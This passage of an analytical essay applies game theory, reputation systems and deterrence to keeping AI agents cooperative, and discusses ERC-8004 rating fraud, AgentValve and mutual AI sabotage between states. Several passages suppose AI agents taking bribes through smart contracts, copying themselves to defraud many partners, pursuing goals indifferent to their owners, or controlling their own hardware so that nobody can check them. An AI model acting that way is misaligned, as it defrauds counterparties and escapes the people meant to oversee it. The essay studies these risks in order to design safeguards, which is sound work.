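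Combining the two methods, so that the other producers punish a shirker too, can reduce effort, because the enforcer also benefits from their work and loses when they withhold it. In one version, the others stop working for a round while the shirker "repents" by working as normal. Adding this to the strong enforcer reduces the sustainable effort from 3.16 to 0.77, because the enforcer now has less to gain by punishing. The combination helps only when the enforcer does less than 1 unit of harm for each unit it spends. If it does half a unit, repentance raises effort from 0.05 to 0.14, which is still less than the group would manage with no enforcer.

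Repeating the punishment doesn't help either. An agent that expects further penalties for having shirked has less reason to start working again. And if the enforcer spreads each penalty over several rounds, an agent that shirks in every round loses less in total.

### Hierarchies, theft and bribes

Acemoglu and Wolitzky extend the circle to a hierarchy. Level 1 enforcers punish producers, level 2 enforcers punish level 1, and so on. The top level has nobody above it, but if it fails to act, the producers stop cooperating. Cooperation therefore survives one negligent official and collapses only if every higher level fails in turn. The top enforcers in this model have a continuing stake in what the producers do, unlike the monitors in Strulovici's chain, who deal with one case and earn only their reward for it.

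A system such as AgentCity could use this idea by paying its human panel from fees that agents would stop paying if the panel failed. The agents would need to notice the failure and be able to leave.

The same threat can deter an enforcer from stealing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that if seizing the producers' property is as observable as failing to punish, the producers can respond to both in the same way. The arrangement that gives the enforcer the strongest reason to punish then also gives it the strongest reason not to steal. But the threat only deters thefts worth less than the future cooperation the enforcer would lose. In the example with the strong enforcer, that cooperation is worth 0.79 to it, so it would steal if it could take 1 in a single round. The threat can deter much larger thefts when the players are patient. If δ were 0.9 and each producer put in 4, the most efficient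 level, future cooperation would be worth 72 to the enforcer.

Bribery is harder to deter. An offender facing the strong enforcer would lose 3.16 to punishment, so it would pay a lot to escape. It could put the bribe in a smart contract that pays out only if no punishment occurs. A bribe paid in advance wouldn't work, because the enforcer would still have the same reason to punish after receiving it. Suppose the offender offers 1 through the contract. Both it and the enforcer would gain, and the other three producers would bear the loss. The enforcer saves the 0.79 cost of punishing but loses future cooperation worth 0.79, so its net gain is the bribe of 1. The offender avoids losing 3.16, but pays 1 and loses future cooperation worth 0.24 to it, for a net gain of 1.92.

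The group can rule out every such deal only if the offender and the enforcer together would lose at least as much from the end of cooperation as they would save by skipping the punishment. This condition limits each producer's effort to about 0.33 and the group's total to 7.8, only slightly better than the 7.2 it could have with no enforcer. Most of the strong enforcer's value in this example therefore depends on its inability to make binding side deals, and the tools that let AI agents make binding agreements could also be used for bribes.

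### Why the good equilibrium and not another

All of these games also have an equilibrium in which nobody cooperates and nobody punishes. Showing that a cooperative equilibrium exists is therefore not enough reason to expect it. Basu and the economist Roger Myerson centre their accounts of law on this problem.

*The republic of beliefs*, a 2015 World Bank paper by Basu, criticises the usual economic analysis of crime, in which a fine changes what a citizen wants to do and officials impose it automatically. It argues that law influences behaviour through people's beliefs and expectations. *Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021) gives the example of a driver who obeys the speed limit for fear of the traffic police, who in turn punish speeding for fear of being punished themselves.

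In slides for a development conference, Basu puts the enforcer into the prisoner's dilemma as a third player. Two citizens choose whether to obey a rule, and the enforcer chooses whether to fine violators:

| | Enforcer doesn't fine | Enforcer fines |
|---|---|---|
| Both obey | 7 each; enforcer 0 | 7 each; enforcer 1 |
| One violates | violator 8, other 1; enforcer 2 | violator 6, other 1; enforcer 1 |
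| Both violate | 2 each; enforcer 2 | 0 each; enforcer 1 |

If the citizens expect fines, obeying is better for each of them whatever the other does. When both obey, the enforcer gets 1 by fining and 0 otherwise, so it keeps its policy of fining. If the citizens expect no fines, both violate the rule. The enforcer then gets 2 by not fining and 1 by fining, so it keeps its policy of not fining. Both outcomes are equilibria whether or not the rule is written into law, because writing it down doesn't change the payoffs.

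Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016) generalise the point in *Laws and Authority* by imagining a "Game of Life" that includes everyone and every physically possible action. Passing a law adds no actions to this game and changes no physical consequences, so its equilibria stay the same. If a country's tax officials, judges and jailers all behaved as though there were a 12.27 per cent income tax, people would pay it even if no such law existed. A judge or jailer who refused to cooperate would face dismissal or prison. Conversely, almost everyone in Connecticut ignored a law against contraceptives for years, including the officials who could have enforced it.

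Basu and Myerson reply that people select an equilibrium through a focal point, which is anything that draws everyone's attention to the same equilibrium. Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* describes strangers who sit in a circle and each write down one person's name. If all the names match, everyone gets $100 and the person named gets $200. Otherwise they get nothing. Before they write, someone puts a crown on one player's head. The crown doesn't change the payoffs, but it gives each player a good reason to write the crowned player's name, because the others will probably do the same.

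Myerson uses the same idea to explain property. Two people find $20 on the ground. If both claim it, they fight and both lose something, and if only one claims it, that person gets it. Each will back down if the other is sure to claim, so a shared belief about who owns the money is enough to settle the dispute. Myerson remarks that adding a policeman wouldn't explain ownership, because we would still need to explain why the policeman should arrest the right person. He then imagines an island where such disputes happen daily. The islanders could appoint a leader to say who claims what, such as the tallest islander or the winner of a chess tournament, and everyone would obey as long as they expected the others to. But they might instead come to expect a bully to always claim everything, which would also be an equilibrium.

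A focal point can only select among equilibria. In Myerson's circle, if each player instead got $100 whenever anyone wrote that player's name, all of them would write their own names and ignore the crown. Similarly, a published constitution for AI agents could lead arbiters to expect diligence from each other, but it couldn't make diligence worthwhile for an arbiter that would lose nothing by being lazy.

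Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, proposes a test of whether rules are enforceable. Rules pass if each player's best choice is legal whenever everyone else acts legally. Hurwicz considered a stricter condition, under which obeying had to be better even when others cheat. Several incompatible sets of rules may pass Myerson's test in the same society. He regards this as realistic because real constitutions depend on tradition and shared ideas of legitimacy.

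Some evidence suggests that legislation alone is a weak focal point. Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, manipulated participants' beliefs about the legal environment in a laboratory experiment. They concluded that introducing an anti-corruption law isn't enough, as Basu's theory predicts.

Agents may also learn which equilibrium they are in. *Endogenous Institutions and Game-theoretic Analysis* discusses Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's result that players who know only their own payoffs and patience eventually learn to predict each other's behaviour, as long as their initial beliefs gave some probability to what actually happens. Commonly known rules help by giving everyone similar starting beliefs. A platform's operator could supply those rules for AI agents. However, a group can also learn to expect a bad equilibrium. Whether language models punish as these theories predict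 is an empirical question.

### Whether the punishment survives the breach

If the enforcer fails to punish someone in the good equilibrium, the producers are supposed to stop working forever. With the strong enforcer, the group would then lose 15.8 in every later round. Everyone, including the innocent producers, would gain by agreeing to forget the incident. But an enforcer that expects the producers to forgive it has no reason to punish. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that other economists have criticised threats of general collapse on these grounds.

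One remedy is to choose punishments that the punishers don't want to cancel. Under the defect-for-deviate rule described earlier, the victim of a breach gets 0 in the punishment round and would get −1 by forgiving, so it has no reason to forgive for free. The offender would gain 2 by escaping punishment, so it could buy forgiveness at any price between 1 and 2 and leave both sides better off. Such renegotiation weakens the deterrent but doesn't remove it. At a price of 1.5, a breach that gains 1 is still unprofitable if δ is at least ⅔.

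The producers could replace a failed enforcer instead of ending cooperation. They would lose little by doing so, which makes the threat more believable, but it works only if the enforcer loses something when dismissed, such as its fees. Several enforcers can also punish one another. In the version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model with several enforcers, the others punish the negligent one while production stops for one round, and then everyone returns to normal.

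Mahoney and Sanchirico raise a different doubt, which they call the counterfactual problem. Equilibrium theory requires players to keep believing that everyone follows the equilibrium strategy, even after they see someone violate it. If A breaks the rule and B fails to punish A, B is supposed to fear punishment by C. But B has just seen A break the rule and has so far broken it without consequence itself, so B might reasonably conclude that C has abandoned the rule too. They therefore think law is needed to sustain a cooperative equilibrium, as well as to help people find it.

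Adding law doesn't solve the problem if police and judges are also players whose duties rest on the same kind of belief. There is a better answer when breaches are rare accidents, because a single failure is then weak evidence of what C will do. If agents can read each other's programs, B could also check that C's code still contains an instruction to punish, but B would need assurance that C is running that code.

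### Mistakes and hidden breaches

The examples so far assume that everyone sees everything and nobody acts by mistake. When agents do make mistakes, threatening to end all cooperation is dangerous. Suppose that each of five producers accidentally shirks in 1 round out of 100, and any lapse ends cooperation for good. The chance that they are still cooperating after 100 rounds is less than 1 per cent. With four producers and an enforcer, cooperation ends only if a producer slips and the enforcer fails to punish in the same round. If the enforcer also fails 1 time in 100, the chance that cooperation lasts 100 rounds is about 96 per cent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky see this as another advantage of specialised enforcement, and cite accounts of Somalia in which small offences started feuds and even wars between tribes.

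These results also hold under some limits on what agents can see. In this version of the model, producers and enforcers from large populations meet in random groups. Each player sees what happens in its own group and learns only the most recent behaviour of the players it meets. If the sustainable level of cooperation is high enough, enforcers can still support as much cooperation as they could with full information. An enforcer that fails to punish suffers in the next round, because the new producers it meets know about the failure.

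Limited information can also make complicated punishments work better than simple ones. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give an example with two enforcers and four producers, in which a "three strikes and you're out" scheme exploits differences in what the players know. After a third offence in particular circumstances, another producer stops cooperating, but the enforcer does not know this and still punishes at full strength. The scheme raises effort only from 493.827 to 493.830, so the simple arrangement is almost as good in this case.

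Enforcement is harder in large groups. According to Wolitzky, standard results can fail when players are patient but not patient enough for the size of the population, or when a few of them behave irrationally. Even slight uncertainty about what kind of players others are can mean that a community has to punish offenders individually, which requires extensive information and communication. An agreement among thousands of AI agents could not safely rely on all of them reacting to a rumour that one had cheated.

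An enforcer is hardest to keep honest when its breaches usually stay hidden. Myerson describes a model by Gary Becker and George Stigler in which an official can profit from abusing power and is only sometimes caught. The official stays honest if the rewards it would forfeit are worth at least the profit from abuse divided by the chance of detection. A collector that could earn 1.5 by secretly waiving a fine, and would be caught one time in ten, must stand to lose at least 15. The employer could recover the cost of these rewards by making the official pay a deposit on appointment and returning it at retirement. This keeps the official honest, but the employer can now gain by convicting honest officials, keeping their deposits and selling their jobs again, so the employer needs watching instead.

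### An enforcer that needs nobody

Every enforcer in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model benefits from the producers' work. Without that benefit, the producers' threat to stop working would have no effect on it. If the strong enforcer receives only half the benefit that a fellow producer would, the sustainable effort falls from 3.16 to 0.79. If it receives less than about 22 per cent, the group can sustain less effort by relying on the enforcer alone than by having no enforcer. If it receives none, it never punishes and nobody works.

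An enforcer has no financial reason to punish when its income stays the same whatever the producers do, because it can live without their output, replace them or take what it wants by force. An AI company that ran every arbiter on a platform might be in this position if its customers had nowhere else to go. Wealth alone doesn't have this effect, since a rich enforcer still has a reason to punish if it would lose enough income by failing to.

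David Hume, whom Basu quotes, doubted that any ruler is so independent. A tyrant is only "a single man", so his power must rest on what people believe about him and about each other. Mailath and colleagues give the example of a Mafia boss who orders a subordinate to kill an informer. The boss is too frail to hurt the subordinate himself, but the subordinate obeys because he expects the other members to kill him if he doesn't. They would do so for similar reasons.

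Myerson argues that the officials a leader depends on can also keep the leader honest. These officials work for the promise of later rewards. In his model, a ruler can't see whether a provincial governor is corrupt, only whether the province suffers crises, which are more common under corrupt rule. After a crisis, the ruler must sometimes dismiss the governor, but not every time, because a governor who was certain to be dismissed would rebel first. The ruler would rather dismiss the governor every time and sell the post to someone new, so other officials have to witness the governor's trial. If the ruler cheats one official, the others stop trusting that they will be rewarded and may misbehave or rebel. In Myerson's view, this is why rulers throughout history have kept courts and councils.

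Such a council protects its own members but gives the ruler no reason to treat outsiders well, and a small group of loyal officials could share the proceeds of robbing everyone else. The council would protect the population only if its members lost something when the population suffered. Econlib quotes a stronger claim, that a government can sustain the rule of law only if it needs private people to help enforce it. In Hadfield and Weingast's account, those people could act together by using a shared scheme to decide what counts as a punishable offence, then withdrawing cooperation from the offender or damaging the offender's reputation.

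Hume's argument depends on the physical weakness of a single human. An AI enforcer that controlled its own hardware and could run many copies of itself might need no officers, jailers or council. The copies would still need electricity, chips and repairs, so the suppliers would have some power over the enforcer unless it could provide these itself or force others to.

A ruler might still choose to limit its own power. Suppose a producer could spend 4 to build something worth 10 to the ruler. If the ruler can always take the finished product without paying, the producer builds nothing and the ruler gets nothing. If the ruler could commit to paying 5, both would gain. Myerson concludes that even an absolute monarch may want to give up the power to decide later who gets what. But the monarch has to give up that power before the producer invests, and someone else must be able to hold the monarch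 to it afterwards. If an enforcer already needs nobody, the people it rules have no way to do this.

The remaining option is to prevent any enforcer from reaching that position. The parties could pay it by the round instead of in advance, have someone else hold its deposits and computing power, and remain able to switch to a competitor. Each of these measures keeps the enforcer's future income dependent on the parties' continued cooperation, which makes *y* greater than zero in the model. The measures have to be in place at the start, while the enforcer still needs the parties enough to accept them.

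## Reputation as the last layer

Customers who can leave will keep an enforcer honest only if they know how it has behaved. A few agents that deal with each other every round can observe this directly. When partners keep changing, agents have to rely on reputation, meaning what they can learn from others about someone's past conduct. People avoid a dishonest ranger or judge because they expect to lose by trusting one, so no further enforcer has to make them do it, and the regress could stop at reputation.

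### A hard dilemma inside an easier one

Reputation alone often fails to protect a shared forest, because each villager gains by cutting too much wood and neighbours rarely see who did it. Villages in Tokugawa-era Japan hired "detectives" to catch and fine offenders. A detective could take bribes, but a corrupt one risked losing the job and the village's respect, and a few detectives are easier to watch than every villager. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model around this difference in *The social leverage effect*.

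In each round, a long-lived "actor" faces one of two situations. With probability *q*, it meets a stranger who decides whether to trust it. Trust is worth *r* to the actor, which can then return the favour at a cost *c*₁ or cheat. With probability 1 − *q*, the actor instead decides whether to contribute *c*₂ to an institution that watches for cheats and fines them. The next stranger has probability *p*₁ of learning what the actor did in the first situation and *p*₂ of learning what it did in the second. Strangers trust actors last seen returning favours or contributing, and avoid those last seen cheating or not contributing. If an actor has a blank record, they trust it with probability σ.

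Without the institution, an actor returns favours only if its discount factor δ is at least

*c*₁ / (*p*₁*q*(*r* − σ*c*₁)).

For the forest, suppose that villagers take turns as ranger and spend the other half of their time seeking access to the trees (*q* = 0.5). Access is worth 2, keeping to the cutting limit lowers a villager's payoff by 0.3, and there is a one-in-four chance that others find out what a villager did. A good reputation is most valuable when nobody trusts a blank record (σ = 0). Even then, a villager would need a δ of at least 0.3/(0.25 × 0.5 × 2) = 1.2 to respect the limit for the sake of reputation. Since δ can't exceed 1, no villager would.

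Patrolling honestly is easier. It costs the ranger only 0.1, and others find out three times in four whether the ranger did it. If the patrols produce an average fine *F* for overcutting and raise the chance of being seen by *m*, the minimum values of δ become:

- for patrolling honestly, *c*₂ / (*q*[*p*₂(*r* − *F*) − (*p*₁ + *m*)σ*c*₂]);
- for respecting the limit, (*c*₁ − *F*) / (*q*(*p*₁ + *m*)[*r* − *F* − σ(*c*₁ − *F*)]).

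If each unit of effort on patrol produces three units of deterrence, split equally between fines and surveillance, and the villagers' discount factors (δ) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then in equilibrium villagers trust blank records (σ = 1). Patrolling honestly requires a δ of about 0.15, so 85 per cent of villagers do it. Their patrols raise the chance of spotting an overcutter from 25 to about 68 per cent and impose an average fine of about 0.13. Respecting the limit now requires a δ of only 0.30, so 70 per cent of villagers respect it.

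The arrangement also works only if a record of honest patrolling predicts good behaviour in the forest. If trusting someone means giving up *k* and a returned favour is worth *b*, at least a fraction *k*/*b* of honest rangers must also respect the limit. With *k* = 0.3 and *b* = 1, that minimum is 30 per cent, and about 82 per cent respect the limit in the example. But if each unit of effort produced only a third of a unit of deterrence, at most about 4 per cent would. Nobody would then have reason to trust a villager for having patrolled, so villagers would stop patrolling.

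Lie-Panis and colleagues argue that reputation solves the problem of who enforces the enforcer rather than moving it up a level. The ranger patrols to keep a good reputation, and strangers refuse access to people with bad reputations because they would expect to lose by trusting them. Refusing requires no sacrifice, unlike second-order punishment. In the regress argument, premise 3 is therefore false, because an enforcer can do its task without another enforcer above it.

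However, the rangers in the model can shirk but can't take bribes to stay silent, and the paper leaves open what happens when people exploit the institution for private gain. Because strangers know only about the previous round, even the most patient villager in the example loses at most about 0.64 from one dishonest turn, so a larger bribe would corrupt anyone. It would help if strangers knew about more rounds. Lee et al. (2014) modelled enforcers who can be corrupt and found that cooperation wins from a considerably wider range of starting points when information about the corrupt ones is available.

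Lie-Panis and colleagues cite a study of 23 human societies in which institutions worked better where people were more honest when nobody was checking. The model predicts this correlation, but it could also arise because good institutions make people more honest.

### The law merchant

The ranger serves one village, but medieval merchants often traded with people from distant towns whom they might never meet again. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) showed how a private judge with no power to seize anything could keep such traders honest. The paper calls this judge the law merchant, after the commercial code that merchants developed.

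Each trade in their model is a prisoner's dilemma. Adding 2 to every payoff in the original table gives suitable numbers: honest traders get 1 each, a cheat gets 2 and the victim −1, and two cheats get 0 each. Before trading, each party can pay *Q* to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment. A victim who asked beforehand can pay *C* to complain, and the judge orders the cheat to pay *J*. If the cheat refuses, the judge records the refusal and nobody deals honestly with that trader again.

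Traders also cheat anyone who didn't consult the judge, so everyone has a reason to check records. If paying *J* costs the cheat exactly *J*, the system is an equilibrium when

(1 − *Q*)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *J* ≥ the larger of *C* and the gain from cheating.

The left side is the value of the future trade that a cheat loses by refusing to pay the judgment. With *Q* = 0.2, *C* = 0.5 and δ = 0.6, it is 1.2, and cheating gains 1. The judge must therefore set *J* between 1 and 1.2. If *J* is lower, cheating is still profitable, and if it is higher, the cheat would rather leave the market than pay. If δ is below about 0.56, no judgment is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough that the cheat will pay it.

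Milgrom and colleagues then let the judge extort traders by threatening to report a false unpaid judgment. They assume that victims can't warn anyone else. In their equilibrium, a trader who has never paid a bribe refuses and doesn't consult the judge that round, so the judge loses a fee and gains nothing. A trader who pays once can expect the judge to demand all the trader's potential gains from trade in every later round, so the trader would do best to cheat its current partner and give up on honest trade. With the same costs, paying and then cheating brings at most 1.8, while refusing preserves future trade worth 0.8δ/(1 − δ). Refusing is better if δ is at least about 0.69, so stopping extortion takes more patience than stopping cheating.

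Bribes from dishonest traders are harder to prevent. A trader with an unpaid judgment could get the judge to hide it, cheat a new partner, refuse to pay again, and share the 1.8 gain with the judge. The victim may never learn why the trader's record was clean. Milgrom and colleagues consider this the most difficult kind of dishonesty to deter and don't solve it. A public ledger would make it harder to hide a judgment once the judge had recorded it, but the judge could still take a bribe not to record it.

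Historians dispute whether the system ever existed in this form. Milgrom and colleagues based it partly on the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. According to an account published by Naked Capitalism (2015), the fairs had no private judges and relied on public institutions, including a dedicated court. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in a survey of economic history, also reject the view that private institutions successfully replaced public ones there. Even Milgrom and colleagues mention that the fairs controlled who could enter and jailed merchants caught cheating. Reputation could still enforce agreements under the model's assumptions, but the fairs are poor evidence that it did so without the threat of force.

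### Registries of AI agents

ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents on blockchains, is meant to give agents public records of this kind. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026. One of its registries gives each agent an identity and another collects ratings. Anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate the agent, without proving that they ever did business with it. The owner can still rate it by opening another account.

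Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
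| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The flags are indirect evidence. They identify reviewers whose accounts received their first money from the same source, which could sometimes be an exchange with many unrelated customers. But the largest flagged groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

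Raising a score costs very little. On each blockchain, one top rating was enough to lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. On Base, that rating cost about 1/259 of the $0.70 the median agent had received in payments. Ruining a score costs just as little because the registry accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. In the law merchant model, only the judge can threaten to ruin a trader's name, and the trader can respond by withholding the judge's fee. The registry lets any stranger make that threat, and the targeted agent has no fee to withhold.

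The standard's designers warn against using a plain average of ratings and expect clients to choose which reviewers to believe, but the services that would rate the reviewers don't exist yet. Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting the influence of each source of funding, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. Evidence of payment wouldn't be enough by itself, because an owner could pay its own agent from a second account and lose only the transaction fee.

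### The price of a new name

Cheap identities also let cheats escape their records. A trader who owes a judgment of 1 in the law merchant's market won't pay if it can return under a new name for 0.1. For the trader to have a reason to pay, a new name must cost at least as much as the judgment, or newcomers must expect to lose that much while they prove themselves. Honest newcomers bear this cost too, so strong protection against cheats also discourages them from entering.

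The forest example has the same weakness. Villagers trust anyone with a blank record, so an overcutter who could change names would lose nothing by being seen. Refusing to trust people with blank records would fix this, and newcomers could still earn trust by serving as rangers. In a market for AI agents, newcomers might start by rerunning tests in other agents' disputes, which takes little effort and gives results that others could easily check.

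*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that owners had registered more than 550,000 agents in blockchain-based markets by October 2026. Its design assumes that fake identities will exist and limits how much they can steal. Each agent states how much it is willing to risk on each agent it trusts, and a payment goes through only if a chain of such links has enough unused capacity to cover it. If two links, each worth 10, lead from honest agents to a group of fake ones, the honest agents can have at most 20 at risk, no matter how many members the group adds or how highly they rate each other.

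The payment reserves capacity on every link it uses. A good or neutral review releases that capacity, and a bad review destroys it. A malicious buyer could do damage by leaving false bad reviews, but unlike in ERC-8004, this costs money, because the buyer can gain standing among honest agents only by first paying honest sellers and giving them good reviews. If chains can have at most five links, each dollar the buyer has paid honest sellers lets it destroy at most four dollars of capacity among honest agents.

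In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit. Approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which is trivial for large payments but not for an agent that has earned $0.70 in total. AgentValve also depends on "TrustRoots", a set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and uses reputation only for the agents below them. TrustRoots supply the first links, which new sellers pay a fee to get.

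### Copies, updates and one large theft

A reputation deters cheating only if it is worth more than the best opportunity to cheat. In the law merchant's market, at δ = 0.9, an honest trader's future business is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. A trader entrusted with goods worth 10 therefore does better to keep them and never trade again. A high reputation score can increase the temptation to cheat by encouraging clients to entrust an agent with more. Most agents on Base had so little income that losing future business would hardly deter them from stealing a $50 deposit.

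Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and shut down AI agents at will, so agents may lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation needs. The chance of being shut down after any round lowers an agent's effective δ, possibly below the value of about 0.56 that the law merchant's system needed in the example. This matters less if the agent acts for an owner who will stay in business, because the owner has a reputation to lose. But an agent that pursued its own goals might have no reason to care what happened to its owner's reputation after it was shut down.

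An agent that can copy itself can use one reputation to cheat many partners at once. If it normally makes one trade per round, it could start a hundred copies under the same name and have each cheat a different partner before any victim complains. Together the copies would gain 100 and lose a name worth 7.2. A registry that updates records only after a complaint can't prevent this. AgentValve can limit the damage because each payment reserves capacity before the next one goes through, so the hundred copies would share one limit.

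Retraining weakens a record in a different way. In the social leverage model, an agent's patience never changes, so its past conduct is a good guide to its future conduct. But an update could make an honest agent dishonest, or leave it honest but less competent. How much this matters depends on the stakes. A client who risks 0.3 to gain work worth 1 needs only a 30 per cent chance of honest service, but one who risks 0.95 needs a 95 per cent chance, and the old version's record may not justify that much confidence in the new one.

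The record can still give the owner an incentive to deal fairly after an update, since clients will leave if the new version cheats them. It is therefore more useful as something the owner could lose than as a forecast of what the model will do. A careful client could trust the owner's motives but test the new version before relying on its skill.

An agent's reputation no longer works as a deposit against fraud if its owner can sell the identity that carries it. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, and an owner can also change the file that describes the service behind one. A buyer could acquire years of good ratings and use them to commit a single fraud. Xiong and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the scores of agents registered on several blockchains, so a bad record in one market may not follow an agent to the next.

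The registry that Blycha and colleagues propose would tie each record to a legally identified owner, which would address most of these problems, including copies under different names. Xiong and colleagues suggest a step in this direction, limiting influence per person or organisation instead of per account. But a cheat could pay the registrar for a clean name. If agents certified by a registrar kept defrauding people, clients might notice and could stop accepting its certificates. As with the ranger, this would work only if the registrar were easier to watch than the agents it certified and had more to lose than a cheat could pay.

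## Mutual deterrence

The prospect of losing future business can't stop an agent from stealing something worth more than that business, but the victim's threat of serious harm in return may. If each party can hurt the other badly enough, both may keep an agreement without any judge, registrar or circle of clients.

In Telser's self-enforcing agreements, the victim of a breach can only walk away. A party therefore breaks the agreement if and only if its gain from doing so now exceeds the expected present value of continuing. Deterrence adds the harm from retaliation to what the offender stands to lose.

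The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the logic of retaliation during the Cold War. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argues that even enemies usually share an interest in avoiding some outcomes, and that deterrence works by threatening force without using it. For deterrence to protect an agreement, each party must be able to see a breach and tell who committed it. The victim must still be able to retaliate after an attack, and the attacker must believe that the victim would. Each party must also expect to be left alone if it keeps the agreement.

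Threats to retaliate are hard to believe because retaliation usually hurts the retaliator too. If someone threatens to blow up the room you are both in unless you close the window, you won't believe them if they can still back out. They must somehow have left themselves no choice. An AI agent could make this kind of commitment by delegating retaliation to a program that it can't stop and that the other party can read.

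Schelling uses the example of a gunman with six bullets who holds up twenty men to illustrate the need to reward restraint. The men can threaten to rush him, but he has no reason to surrender if he expects them to kill him afterwards. So they must also promise to spare him, and he must believe the promise.

### When a first strike pays

Suppose an agreement is worth 10 a round to each of two agents with a discount factor of 0.9, so it is worth 100 to each in all. Either agent could launch a first strike, such as an attack on the other's servers that also disables its means of retaliation. A successful strike wins 300. If the strike fails, the victim retaliates and the striker loses 100. The agreement ends in both cases. If *p* is the chance of success, striking is worth

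300*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 400*p* − 100.

This exceeds 100 only if *p* is above one half. Neither agent has a reason to strike as long as both agents' chances stay below one half and each expects them to stay there.

The threshold moves when the conditions for deterrence change:

| Change to the example | Striking pays if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Retaliation costs the striker 500 | 75% |
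| The discount factor is 0.5, so the agreement is worth 20 | 30% |
| The victim of a failed strike never retaliates, and the agreement just ends | 33% |
| The victim of a failed strike identifies the striker half the time, and otherwise the agreement continues | 33% |

If the victim could never identify the striker, any chance of success would be enough, because a failed attempt would cost nothing.

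RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, criticised planners who tried to deter an attack by matching the enemy's weapons. Deterrence depends on how many weapons would be left after the attack. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

Large arsenals can be more stable than small ones. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its enemy, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. Cutting the country's force to 100 takes about 200 attacking missiles if it starts with 200, about 800 if it starts with 400, and about 2,400 if it starts with 800. Under a treaty that allows each side 200 missiles, either could therefore disarm the other without cheating, whereas under a limit of 800 an attacker would need three times its quota.

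### When one side grows stronger

Suppose that agent A is improving quickly, and its chance of a successful strike will reach 60 per cent next round. Striking will then be worth 140 to A, more than the agreement. Agent B can foresee this. If the victim of a successful strike loses 100, B can expect to gain 10 by waiting this round and lose 60 in the next, for a total of −44 after discounting. B does better to strike now if its own chance of success is above 14 per cent.

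A can foresee B's reasoning. Suppose B's chance of success is 20 per cent. One round before B would strike, waiting is worth −8 to A, so A should strike if its own chance of success is above 23 per cent. Both would have preferred to keep an agreement worth 100 to each, but A's expected growth has given each a reason to attack at odds it would otherwise have refused.

A promise by A not to use its new strength wouldn't help, since A would gain by breaking it. The agents could instead divide the benefits differently. If A received 15 a round and B received 5, the agreement would be worth 150 to A, more than a strike would be worth with a 60 per cent chance of success. B, with its 20 per cent chance, would still prefer 50 to striking. But if A's chance rose above 75 per cent, a strike would be worth more to A than the agreement's full value of 200, so no division could deter it.

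A could also make itself less dangerous in a way that B can check, or help B protect its means of retaliation. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. He adds that a nation close to acquiring a decisive surprise weapon may have reason to renounce it, if it can find a way, to prevent a desperate last-minute attack.

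Fear can cause an attack even when neither side is growing stronger. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason themselves into attacking. His example is a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

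In one version of the model, each side gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if only it attacks, −0.5 if only the other attacks, and 0 if both attack. Each also has a known probability of attacking by mistake or irrationally. If that probability is 20 per cent for both, holding back has an average payoff of 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. At 80 per cent, holding back has an average payoff of 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Fear of an accidental attack doesn't change either side's choice until the risk passes 50 per cent, when war becomes certain.

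### Sabotage between states that build AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply deterrence to states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of such a system before it succeeds. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. To keep the standoff stable, states would tell each other what they would not tolerate, allow inspections, and build data centres far from cities.

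In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that sabotage threats would work like nuclear deterrence. They point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. The threat of sabotage may also not be believable, because the target could threaten a worse response. In 2018, for example, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

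That threat would probably remain credible even against advanced AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that an AI-powered attack on a nuclear arsenal would probably not disable all of it and could leave dozens of warheads. If so, superintelligence would not let a state dominate a nuclear rival at will. That would weaken the motive for sabotage and make sabotage more dangerous.

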